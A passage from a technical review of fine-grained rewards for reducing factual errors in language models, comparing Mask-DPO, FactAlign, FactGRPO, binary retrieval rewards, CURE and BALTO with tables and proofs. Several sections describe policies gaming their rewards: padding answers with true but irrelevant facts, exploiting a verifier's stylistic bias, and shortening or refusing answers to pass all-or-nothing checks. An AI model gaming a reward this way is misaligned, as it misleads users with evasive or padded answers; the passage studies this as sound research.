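$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j=1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})},$$

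$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l).$$

The first sum runs over the preferred answer and keeps its true sentences. The second runs over the rejected answer and keeps its false ones. In the Curie pair, the physics sentence goes up, the literature sentence goes down, and the other two have no direct effect. (Gu and colleagues rank answers by their share of true sentences, so these two would tie, but longer answers can both contain errors and still differ in score.)

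The mask also lets the policy learn from sentences that the two answers share. If both open with the same true sentence, Mask-DPO counts it in the preferred answer and masks it in the rejected one, so the sentence becomes more probable. A shared false opening becomes less probable. Under plain DPO, a shared opening would not affect training in either case.

A masked sentence still affects training as context for the sentences after it. If a preferred answer gives the wrong year for Curie's chemistry prize and then correctly says where she died, Mask-DPO trains the policy to write the correct sentence after the incorrect one. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), a paper on models that describe images, criticizes Mask-DPO for not fully considering the effects of masking. In its experiments, the results depended strongly on which unscored context was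 used.

### Mask-DPO against plain DPO

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions covering 2,682 topics. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the annotator ANAH-v2 labelled every sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of hallucination-free sentences formed a pair. Gu and colleagues discarded pairs whose preferred answer had no true sentence or whose rejected answer had no false one.

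The in-domain test had 177 questions on topics outside the training set. The plain DPO run used the same setup without the mask. FActScore served as a second judge because ANAH-v2, the first judge, had also labelled the training data.

| Training | Hallucination-free sentences | Hallucinated sentences | Share hallucination-free | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
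| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Plain DPO achieves about two-thirds of Mask-DPO's improvement on both measures. The sentence counts fit the theory well. Plain DPO removes more than half of the hallucinated sentences but also loses a few correct ones, whereas Mask-DPO removes more hallucinated sentences and adds correct ones. The nine-point gap between the two methods is also large compared with the effect of changing the training questions. Two Mask-DPO models trained on random halves of the data scored 70.6% and 71.1%.

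The benefit of the mask looks much smaller when measured with FActScore. Compared with plain DPO, Mask-DPO reduces incorrect facts per answer only from 18.98 to 18.59 and raises correct facts from 5.71 to 5.90. One reason may be that ANAH-v2 counts sentences without facts as hallucination-free. Mask-DPO therefore raises the probability of filler in preferred answers, and the test counts that filler as a success. In the paper's one sample answer, about a Māori pendant called a hei-tiki, the trained model ends with a summary of what it has already written and "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!"

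The mask reduced the number of pairs needed to reach a given ANAH-v2 score. Mask-DPO scored 69.0% when trained on one question per topic, a third of the data, which was slightly above plain DPO with all the data. This result depended on covering the full range of topics. When Mask-DPO was trained on all three questions for a third of the topics, it scored 65.0%.

The out-of-domain test asked for 183 biographies. Here Gu and colleagues did not compare DPO with and without the mask. The nearest comparison is FactTune, an earlier DPO method that ranks answers by FActScore:

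| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.3% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 38.0% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.4% |

Mask-DPO's biographies have less than half as many incorrect facts as the untrained model's, but also 28% fewer correct ones. Mask-DPO beats FactTune by only 1.4 points, and the two methods used different labels as well as different losses.

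The labels can matter as much as the mask. On the in-domain test, with ANAH-v2 as the judge, FactTune scored 56.8% and plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels scored 68.4%. Gu and colleagues attribute this 11.6-point difference mainly to the labels, and it is larger than the nine-point gain from the mask. With FActScore as the judge, however, the labels made a difference of only 0.8 points and the mask 2.1.

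Finer credit did not always help. SePO, another preference method, which uses a separate model to estimate which tokens matter, scored 58.5% on the ANAH-v2 measure, ten points below plain DPO. Gu and colleagues suspect that the separate model failed because it had not been trained for their task.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so models trained with DPO learn to give much shorter answers. On the in-domain questions in *Mask-DPO*, the total number of sentences fell by 30% with plain DPO and 24% with the mask.

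### Labelling one sentence at a time

DPO needs two alternatives to compare, which makes it awkward to apply to single sentences. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only one answer and a label, good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With equal weight on good and bad answers, the loss for one answer is

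$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is good},\\ 1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell)) & \text{if it is bad}, \end{cases} \qquad \ell = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model. The loss falls when a good answer's probability rises by more than this drift, or when a bad answer's probability falls. Updates are largest when $\ell$ is near $z_0$ and shrink toward zero far from it. This limits the damage from mislabelled answers, but the policy may fail to learn from correct labels on difficult answers.

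A single label for a long answer still affects all its sentences alike. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, add a second KTO loss, called fKTO, in which each sentence counts as a separate answer to the prompt plus all the preceding sentences. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}},$$

where fKTO averages over the sentences of an answer. GPT-3.5 splits the answer into atomic claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and the same verdicts supply both kinds of label. A sentence is good only if Wikipedia supports all its claims. A whole answer is good if its $F_1@100$, which combines precision with a target of 100 claims, is above 0.75.

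The whole-answer label penalizes short answers as well as inaccurate ones. An answer with no errors still needs more than 60 supported claims to pass the 0.75 threshold. The Curie biography has only seven, so its $F_1@100$ is about 0.13, and the whole-answer loss lowers the probability of all its sentences. The sentence loss lowers the probability of only the middle sentence, which gives a wrong year, and raises the probability of the true first and last sentences.

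### Removing the sentence-level loss

Huang and Chen trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on a mixture of general preference data and factuality data. They tested it on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers about specific subjects. All the trained models in this table except the last had one round of training:

| Training | $F_1@100$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 61.7 | 77.4 |
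| General preferences only | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| General preferences and whole-answer factuality labels | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| The same plus sentence-level labels | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| Full method, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6 |

The third and fourth rows are the controlled comparison. Adding the sentence loss raises $F_1@100$ by 4.0 points and precision by 5.2. Without it, training lowered precision below that of the starting model. The whole-answer labels encourage the model to write more, and the sentence labels seem to keep the added text accurate. Over three rounds, the average number of claims per answer rose from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose by about two points.

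This comparison nearly isolates granularity, since both runs use the same model, answers and claim verdicts. But the sentence loss also adds a new objective by rewarding precision, while the whole-answer label depends heavily on the number of claims. Huang and Chen also raised precision by basing more of their training labels on precision and fewer on recall. Whole-answer precision labels might therefore have produced part of the 5.2-point gain, but the ablation did not test them. Removing the sentence loss also reduces the weight of factuality data relative to general preferences.

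Changing a single setting also had almost as large an effect as removing the sentence loss. Raising the whole-answer threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered the complete method's one-round $F_1@100$ from 77.1 to 73.7. Huang and Chen report that fKTO occasionally made training unstable, possibly because sentence labels were rare among the general data. In an independent reproduction, Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the released model improved on its base model, but their retrained version did not.

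### Fixed answers and new ones

Preference training allows a cleaner comparison than online reinforcement learning in one respect, because the runs can train on the same answers. In online training, changing the reward changes what the policy writes, so two runs soon train on different text. The *Mask-DPO* runs with and without the mask used the same pairs and labels, as did the one-round *FactAlign* runs with and without the sentence loss. The difference in results therefore can't come from one policy having found better answers to learn from. This supports the idea that more precise credit can help by itself, although the mask's effect was small when measured by the independent judge.

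For the same reason, these experiments can't show whether sentence-level rewards help a policy explore, meaning find better answers than it usually writes. They also don't test whether dense rewards make a value model's predictions easier, because they don't use a value model. If training leads the policy to make new errors, a fixed dataset has no labels for them.

In both papers, the results depended heavily on the source of the answers. When Gu and colleagues built their pairs from the answers of another model, InternLM2-7B, Mask-DPO's score fell from 77.5% to 59.4%, a drop twice as large as the gain from the mask. When they gave Llama a reference document for writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones, the score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model. Huang and Chen collected new prompts, answers and verdicts from the current policy before each round, and going from one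 round to three added 9.4 points of $F_1@100$. Training longer on the same data made the results worse.

Mask-DPO's success with a third of the pairs also does not show that an online method would need fewer rollouts. Building the full dataset required sampling and labelling about 257,000 answers (32 for each of 8,046 questions) before training began, and this produced at most 8,046 pairs.

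## Whole-response rewards built from claim checks

An online method can check every claim in a response and still give the whole response a single reward. This avoids having to trace claims back to their tokens, and the reward can include qualities of the whole response, such as whether it answers the question. However, credit assignment is noisier, as it is with any whole-response reward.

### Precision, detail and relevance

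FactGRPO works this way. Researchers at Meta and the University of Washington presented it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference. The policy reasons first and then answers, and VeriScore checks only the answer. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(\text{answer} \succ \text{reference}).$$

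The first term is a slightly lowered precision. The second rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less. For the third, the untrained model writes its own answer to the question and then judges whether that answer or the policy's is better overall. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the policy's answer wins. An output in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

Two answers with 80% precision can get different rewards (shown here without the relevance term):

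| Supported claims | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.727 | 0.749 | 0.947 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.762 | 0.790 | 1.045 |

The longer answer scores higher even without the detail term, because the extra 1 in the denominator lowers the score less as $T$ grows. The extra 1 is also why an answer with a single true claim scores only 0.5.

Early experiments led to the relevance term. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one policy generated a response that identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer about having few details on his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This response scored high on both precision and detail.

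The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on six sets of questions. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, which the paper reports as a 23.1-point fall in hallucination rate. They also tried other combinations of the three terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
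|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main result, a reported 23% increase in supported claims, comes from the fourth row, where $\lambda$ is 0, which turns off the detail term. A reader who looked only at the fact-checking columns would choose the model in the third row, which has the best precision but the worst win rate. Both results arose because the policy padded its answers with true but less relevant statements.

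DPO on pairs ranked by precision came close to FactGRPO's precision, at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Online training with the precision term alone raised the win rate to 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised it by 11 more points, so most of FactGRPO's advantage over DPO in answer quality seems to come from the relevance term. Both training and testing used VeriScore, though with different models running it, and the study had no human fact-checking.

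### No credit for partly true answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue against partial credit. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, checks the complete answer against eight retrieved passages in one pass, without first extracting claims.

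Chen and colleagues mainly argue that a binary reward is harder to game. A policy can raise its share of supported claims without correcting anything, either by adding true facts that nobody asked for or by replacing specific statements with safe generalities, such as "Marie Curie was a famous scientist" instead of the year she won a prize. Under the binary reward, adding such sentences to an answer that contains an error earns nothing. They also consider partial scores noisier, since these depend on style and on imperfect claim checks. Because "I don't know" contradicts no document, the policy can earn the full binary reward by admitting ignorance.

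Their experiments favour the binary reward. The continuous reward in this comparison is VeriScore:

| Model and reward | Incorrect claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Continuous | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 |
| Continuous | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 |
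| Binary | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 |

With the 8B model, the two rewards differ by only three points on long answers. They differ more on AlpacaEval, where the model lost 12.5 points with the continuous reward. However, Chen and colleagues describe this baseline as VeriScore alone and mention no relevance term. FactGRPO's win rate also fell below 50% without that term, so the loss may come from the lack of a relevance term rather than from partial credit.

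Three variants come closer to separating the causes. In the first, the same verifier rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail, and the policy learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles of answer. This is the best evidence in the paper against partial credit. In the second, an answer passed if its VeriScore was at least 0.5, and answers became less useful even though the reward was binary. But that rule passes answers in which half the claims are unsupported, so it hardly tests the effect of requiring answers to be error-free. The third gave credit for the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and the policy drifted toward true but less relevant statements.

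A policy can exploit the binary reward too, by giving short, uninformative answers that rarely contradict anything. This happened in these tests with a KL weight of 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented it.

### One error or ten

An all-or-nothing reward treats an answer with one error exactly like an answer with ten. How much this matters depends on how often the policy writes an error-free answer. Suppose every answer has 20 claims and each claim passes or fails independently:

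| Chance that a claim passes | Error-free answers | Groups of eight with no error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 91% |
| 90% | 12% | 35% |
| 95% | 36% | 3% |

The binary reward is best suited to a policy that already gets nearly everything right, because a group with no error-free answer gives no training signal.

A weaker policy can avoid this problem by writing less. If claims pass 80% of the time, a third of answers are error-free when they contain five claims instead of 20. Adding a claim never raises the expected binary reward, because it multiplies the chance of passing by at most 1. Even a claim that is 99% certain lowers the expected reward slightly. Only the KL penalty, or some other term, counters this incentive to write less.

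Binary RAR worked on biographies, although going by these numbers it should have failed. Before training, Qwen3-8B's biographies averaged 30.0 claims, of which only 8.8 were correct. One likely reason it worked is that the reward penalizes only contradictions. In Song and colleagues' sample of claims, search results supported 55% but contradicted only 2.8%. At those rates, a 20-claim answer would pass a test for contradictions 57% of the time and would almost never pass a test that required support for every claim. The training questions, which came from real chatbot conversations, may also have been easier than requests for biographies. The weakness of this design is that an invented detail passes whenever the retrieved pages don't cover it.

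After training, the biographies averaged 13.6 claims, of which 8.6 were correct. The policy had dropped more than half its claims, and nearly all the dropped claims were wrong.

### A comparison by other researchers

*Only Say What You Know*, a paper from May 2026 that proposes a different method, includes both rewards as baselines. Its continuous reward has precision, detail and relevance terms, like FactGRPO's. The scores are VeriScore's $F_1$, averaged over five test sets:

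| Model | Untrained | Continuous | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward is consistently better. Precision is also similar, except for Qwen3-8B, where the binary reward is 2.4 points higher. Almost all of that difference comes from one test set, on which the binary reward's recall is 11 points lower.

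This tie is limited evidence about the two rewards, because neither improved precision much. With the continuous reward, Llama-3.1-8B's precision went from 62.9% to 63.0%, whereas FactGRPO reported a 23-point gain with a model of the same family and size. The continuous reward improved $F_1$ because recall rose by 13 points. The prompts, starting models and judges all differed from those in the original experiments, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than their baselines. VeriScore also doesn't measure relevance, so these scores don't show whether a continuous reward makes answers less useful.

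### A fixed cost per claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, replace the share of true claims with a sum. In their method, CURE, the policy writes a list of atomic claims with a confidence value for each, and a later step turns the list into prose. If $z_k$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon).$$

The reward subtracts $\epsilon$ for every claim and adds 1 if the claim is supported. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward only when its probability of being supported exceeds $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ sets the policy's confidence threshold. Liu and Wang set $\epsilon$ to 0.6, so a supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6.

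An answer with 8 of 10 claims supported earns 2, the same as an answer with 5 supported claims and no errors. An answer with 16 of 20 supported earns 4, so doubling the length at the same precision doubles the reward. The same doubling adds less than 0.04 to FactGRPO's first term. Unlike the binary reward, the sum also distinguishes one error from ten.

The policy can use the threshold only if it can roughly estimate how likely its claims are to be true. *Only Say What You Know* gives a bound for decisions of this kind. With the values here, if the policy's estimate for a claim is off by at most 10 percentage points, deciding by that estimate lowers expected reward by at most 0.1 compared with deciding by the true probability.

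Liu and Wang compared penalties from 0 to 1 and got the best trade-off between accuracy and recall at 0.6. Recall dropped at a penalty of 1, as expected when a true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts a full point.

An answer must also pass checks on format, relevance, verifiability and agreement with the policy's own reasoning, or it gets −1 instead of the sum. This penalty is too small when the sum is below −1. For example, an answer with 4 of 10 claims supported has a sum of −2, so the policy would get a higher reward by failing one of the checks.

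Liu and Wang apply GRPO's advantage only to the tokens that state claims, so that this stage does not affect the confidence values. But true and false claims in the same list still receive the same advantage.

The reward itself contributed little. Accuracy on biographies rose from 49.2% to 64.7% in the previous stage, which trained the policy to match its confidence to its accuracy, and then to 65.9% in the stage that used the reward. At test time, the method also drops claims with a confidence below 0.8. Liu and Wang compare their 65.9% with the 47.1% published for FactGRPO, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. The same untrained Llama model scored 45.7% in Liu and Wang's study and 25.9% in the FactGRPO study.

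### Omissions, relevance and contradictions

Claim checks cover only what the policy wrote. If a biography of Marie Curie never mentions radioactivity, the omission doesn't make any claim false and can't be traced to a particular token. A reward for completeness therefore has to be based on the whole answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measure omissions with a checklist. The researchers, at Baidu, have the base model answer each training question eight times, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims become the checklist, after the removal of duplicates and unimportant items. During training, a model marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it, which gives two scores:

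$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}}}.$$

If a biography agrees with six items on a ten-item checklist, contradicts one by giving the wrong year for the chemistry prize, and omits the other three, its recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. A separate model estimates the truth of all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The total reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format, and GRPO applies it to the whole rollout.

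The checklist contains only facts that the base model produced at least once in eight attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues restrict it this way to encourage the policy to state more of what it already knows without pushing it to guess. They report that policies rewarded only with FActScore gained precision but lost recall, and that their own method achieved the best balance of the two.

Relevance can be judged partly from short pieces of text. Wu and colleagues scored it for parts of sentences, which would probably flag some of the immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes as irrelevant. But judging whether a response answers the question requires the complete text.

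Claim checks can also miss contradictions between sentences. If sources disagree about someone's year of birth, an answer could give one year at the start and another at the end, with evidence for both. A judge that reads the entire answer might detect the contradiction, though neither FactGRPO nor the Baidu method has a reward term specifically for this.

Dense methods can keep one reward term for qualities of the whole response, such as completeness in Wu and colleagues' method and the correctness of the final answer in FSPO. BALTO has no such term, and many answers contained fewer claims after BALTO training than before.

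It also matters whether the policy can trade the global term against accuracy. In FactGRPO, with $\mu = 0.1$, an answer that wins the comparison with 8 of 10 claims supported scores 0.827, while one that loses it with 9 of 10 supported scores 0.818. CURE's relevance check prevents such a trade because an answer that fails it loses the whole sum.

### All-or-nothing scoring on a released model

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Xiaomi and Peking University, tried an all-or-nothing claim reward on Qwen3-4B and on MiMo-7B-RL-0530, a reasoning model that Xiaomi had already released. Their paper, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, describes this further training, not how Xiaomi built MiMo.

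For long answers, the reward is

$$R = f_{\text{claim}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}.$$

The first term is 1 only if the reference documents support every claim, which is stricter than binary RAR's test for contradictions. The density penalty is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one. So an error-free answer in the right format earns 0.8 if bare and 1 if rich. Adding detail is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error-free answer by less than 20 percentage points.

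When every answer in a group contains an error, the answers' rewards differ only in the density penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these small differences into full-sized advantages, so the most detailed of the faulty answers would get the highest advantage. Wang and colleagues use dynamic sampling, which usually means discarding groups in which all answers succeed or all fail. That would prevent the problem if the filter uses only the claim score.

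They tested the models on LongFact and on biographies. The figures below are for the version that checks only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. The last column is the product of the previous two columns.

| Model and test | Error-free answers | Precision | Claims per answer | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, LongFact | 32.0% → 43.0% | 84.7% → 90.5% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.4 |
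| MiMo, biographies | 1.0% → 21.2% | 19.1% → 32.7% | 19.7 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 74.7% | 89.9% → 96.2% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5.0% → 44.0% | 28.7% → 52.2% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |

Precision rose in every case, but the models' responses also lost correct information, whereas biographies from the binary RAR policy kept almost all of it. Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may explain some of the difference.

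Refusals also count as error-free in the first column. After training, MiMo refused about 20% of the biography questions and Qwen3-4B about 30%, so refusals could account for nearly all of MiMo's 21.2% and about two-thirds of Qwen3-4B's 44.0%.

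## Training speed, stability and cost

Training speed can mean *sample efficiency*, the error rate a policy reaches after a given number of rollouts or update steps, or *resource use*, the time, hardware and verifier calls those steps take. If a dense reward halves the number of steps but makes each one three times as long, it is more sample-efficient, but training takes 1.5 times as long.

The usual argument for dense rewards is that they should need fewer rollouts to average out the noise from errors elsewhere in the answer.

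### Toxicity scores after every sentence

Wu and colleagues measured this effect most cleanly in their experiment on toxic language. They trained GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 web excerpts that tend to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. The model wrote at most 48 tokens per prompt, enough for two or three sentences.

Each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused, so the sentence rewards add up to the whole-response reward minus 1. If toxicity is 0 for empty text, 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.4 after the second and 0.3 after the third, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1. They add up to −0.3, and the whole-response reward is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The toxicity experiment is therefore a better test of reward density than the question-answering experiment, which also changed the labels and the number of scores.

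The results are averages over three training runs, and the toxicity figures are for the most toxic of four continuations of each prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-2 large | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

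Wu and colleagues found that a single whole-response reward cut toxicity by about a third, while sentence-level rewards cut it by 58% with almost no loss of fluency. Toxicity on the development prompts also fell much faster during training with sentence-level rewards. They measured progress in training steps, so the faster drop is a gain in sample efficiency.

The two versions did differ in more than the placement of the reward, because Wu and colleagues tuned each separately. They noticed that a higher KL weight lowered perplexity but raised toxicity, and they chose settings that gave both versions similar perplexity. The single reward ended up with a KL weight of 0.3 and the sentence rewards with 0.1. Equal weights would probably have narrowed the gap in toxicity and widened the gap in perplexity. (In the question-answering experiment, tuning went the other way: 0.2 for the preference reward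 and 0.3 for the fine-grained rewards.)

The setting $\lambda$, which controls how far credit travels back through the text, was 0.99 for the single reward and 0.95 for the sentence rewards. This difference is sensible because a reward on the 48th token would reach the first token with a weight of only 9% at 0.95, compared with 62% at 0.99.

The discount factor $\gamma$ raises a smaller doubt. The two totals are equivalent only if $\gamma$ is 1, so that a reward counts the same wherever it arrives. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a reward on the 16th token would count for 86% of its full value at the start of the text, and one on the 48th token would count for 62%. Training with sentence rewards would then put slightly more weight on early toxicity. The appendix lists $\gamma$ as a setting but gives no value for it, and the parameter labeled "discounting factor" there is $\lambda$. Training from human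 feedback usually leaves $\gamma$ at 1, which would remove the problem.

The size of the effect for factual errors is uncertain. Sentence rewards could help more with facts, because a value model often can't check them from the text alone. Factual answers are also usually longer than 48 tokens, so a final reward comes further from the error. But fact verifiers make mistakes, and a dense reward applies each mistake directly to the words being judged.

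Progress is also less smooth when several dense rewards compete. In the question-answering experiment, the factuality reward rose throughout training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and recovered later. A comparison at step 250 would therefore have shown different effects from one made later in training.

### Learning curves for factual errors

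Li and colleagues plotted faithfulness during training on their three sets of document-based questions. BALTO initially improved faster than GRPO-B (the all-or-nothing reward) and GRPO-D (the share of supported claims), and reached a higher level in fewer steps.

The published curves are less informative about speed than they look. They are fits of the form

$$y = a\,\ln(x+1) + b,$$

where $x$ is the training step and $y$ is faithfulness. All the methods start from the same model, so $b$ should be about the same for each, and the single number $a$ then determines both the early speed and the final level. A method that started quickly and levelled off early would not fit this formula. If one curve ends higher than another, it also has to be higher at every earlier step.

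Fitting a logarithmic curve makes small differences in final scores look like large savings in steps. Suppose one method gains 60 points of faithfulness in 100 steps and another gains 55. On the fitted curve, the first method passes 55 points at about step 68, so it appears to need a third fewer steps, although the methods end only five points apart. Measuring speed separately would require the unfitted scores from several runs.

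### Small gradients and noisy gradients

Li and colleagues also recorded the *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient at each training step. On RAGTruth, BALTO's norm averaged 0.020, compared with averages of 0.145 to 0.214 for the whole-response methods. BALTO's norm also varied less from step to step. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of less noise and more stable training.

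BALTO should have smaller gradient norms than GRPO even if its updates are just as noisy. In an answer with 2 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, the absolute values of BALTO's advantages add up to 4, an average of 0.095 per token. GRPO scales the advantages in a group to a typical size of 1 and gives every token an advantage. The formulas alone therefore make GRPO's advantages roughly ten times larger in this example. BALTO also assigns zero advantage to every token in an error-free answer, so its gradients should shrink further as the policy improves.

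Gradient noise matters in proportion to the signal, so gradient norms alone are a poor measure of it. Dividing all of GRPO's advantages by ten would make its gradient norms ten times smaller without changing the direction of the updates. This would have almost no effect on training with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients. A better test of noise would compute gradients from many batches with the policy held fixed and compare their average with their spread.

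On RAGTruth, BALTO reached 98% faithfulness after changing about 12% of the model's stored parameter values, while GRPO-B changed about 17% and reached 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that changing fewer parameters puts less of the model's general ability at risk. That is plausible, but the number of changed values doesn't directly measure what the model has forgotten. It also partly reflects the size of the updates, because low-precision number formats round away very small changes.

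### BALTO's first theorem

Li and colleagues support their argument about noise with a theorem on gradient variance, meaning how much the gradient varies around its average. It compares BALTO with GRPO under an all-or-nothing reward. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in an answer, $N^-$ the number of wrong ones and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one token's gradient term. The theorem gives a lower limit for GRPO's variance and an upper limit for BALTO's:

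$$V_{\text{GRPO}} \ge T\sigma^2, \qquad V_{\text{BALTO}} \le 4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]\,\sigma^2.$$

If $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]$ is less than $T$, BALTO must therefore have the lower variance.

The first limit holds because GRPO gives every token the same advantage, and the average squared advantage is 1. If the gradient terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to $T\sigma^2$, and positive correlation only increases the total. In BALTO, the penalties and the positive credit each have a total size of $N^-$. In the worst case, all $2N^-$ units add in the same direction, and the variance is $(2N^-)^2\sigma^2$. The proof assumes that each token's gradient term has the same covariance matrix and that the average correlation between tokens is not negative.

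Their own pilot study provides a way to test the condition. If 2.77% of the tokens in every answer are wrong, then $N^- = 0.0277\,T$, and the condition becomes

$$4\,(0.0277\,T)^2 < T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T < 326.$$

So the guarantee covers answers of up to about 326 tokens, with at most nine wrong tokens. The limit is lower when errors are spread unevenly across answers, because the formula squares each answer's number of wrong tokens before averaging. If a third of the answers had no errors and the errors were split equally among the rest, the limit would be about 217 tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that a small share of wrong tokens doesn't guarantee the condition.

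The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so longer answers that fail it don't refute the claim. The upper limit for BALTO is also very conservative. A 600-token answer with the same error share and 300 supported tokens has about 17 wrong tokens, which gives an upper limit of about $1{,}105\,\sigma^2$, well above GRPO's $600\,\sigma^2$. But if the gradient terms were uncorrelated, BALTO's variance would be only about $18\,\sigma^2$.

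The theorem does not account for the strength of the signal. It compares raw variances, which depend on scale just as gradient norms do, so dividing GRPO's advantages by ten would reduce its variance by a factor of 100. It also covers only the variation among answers with the same reward and the same pattern of right and wrong tokens, before clipping and length normalization. Li and colleagues state these last restrictions and describe the result as "formal motivation" rather than a tight guarantee for the real optimizer.

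### BALTO's second theorem

The other theorem concerns the beginning and end of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy writes an error-free answer. With a reward of 1 for such an answer and 0 for any other, GRPO's average gradient is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{error-free}] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{faulty}]\big),$$

where $G$ is the sum of an answer's gradient terms. When $p$ is close to 0, the square root is too, and the policy learns very little. When $p$ is close to 1, a rare faulty answer gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which grows without limit. BALTO's average gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest when nearly every answer contains an error and fades as errors disappear.

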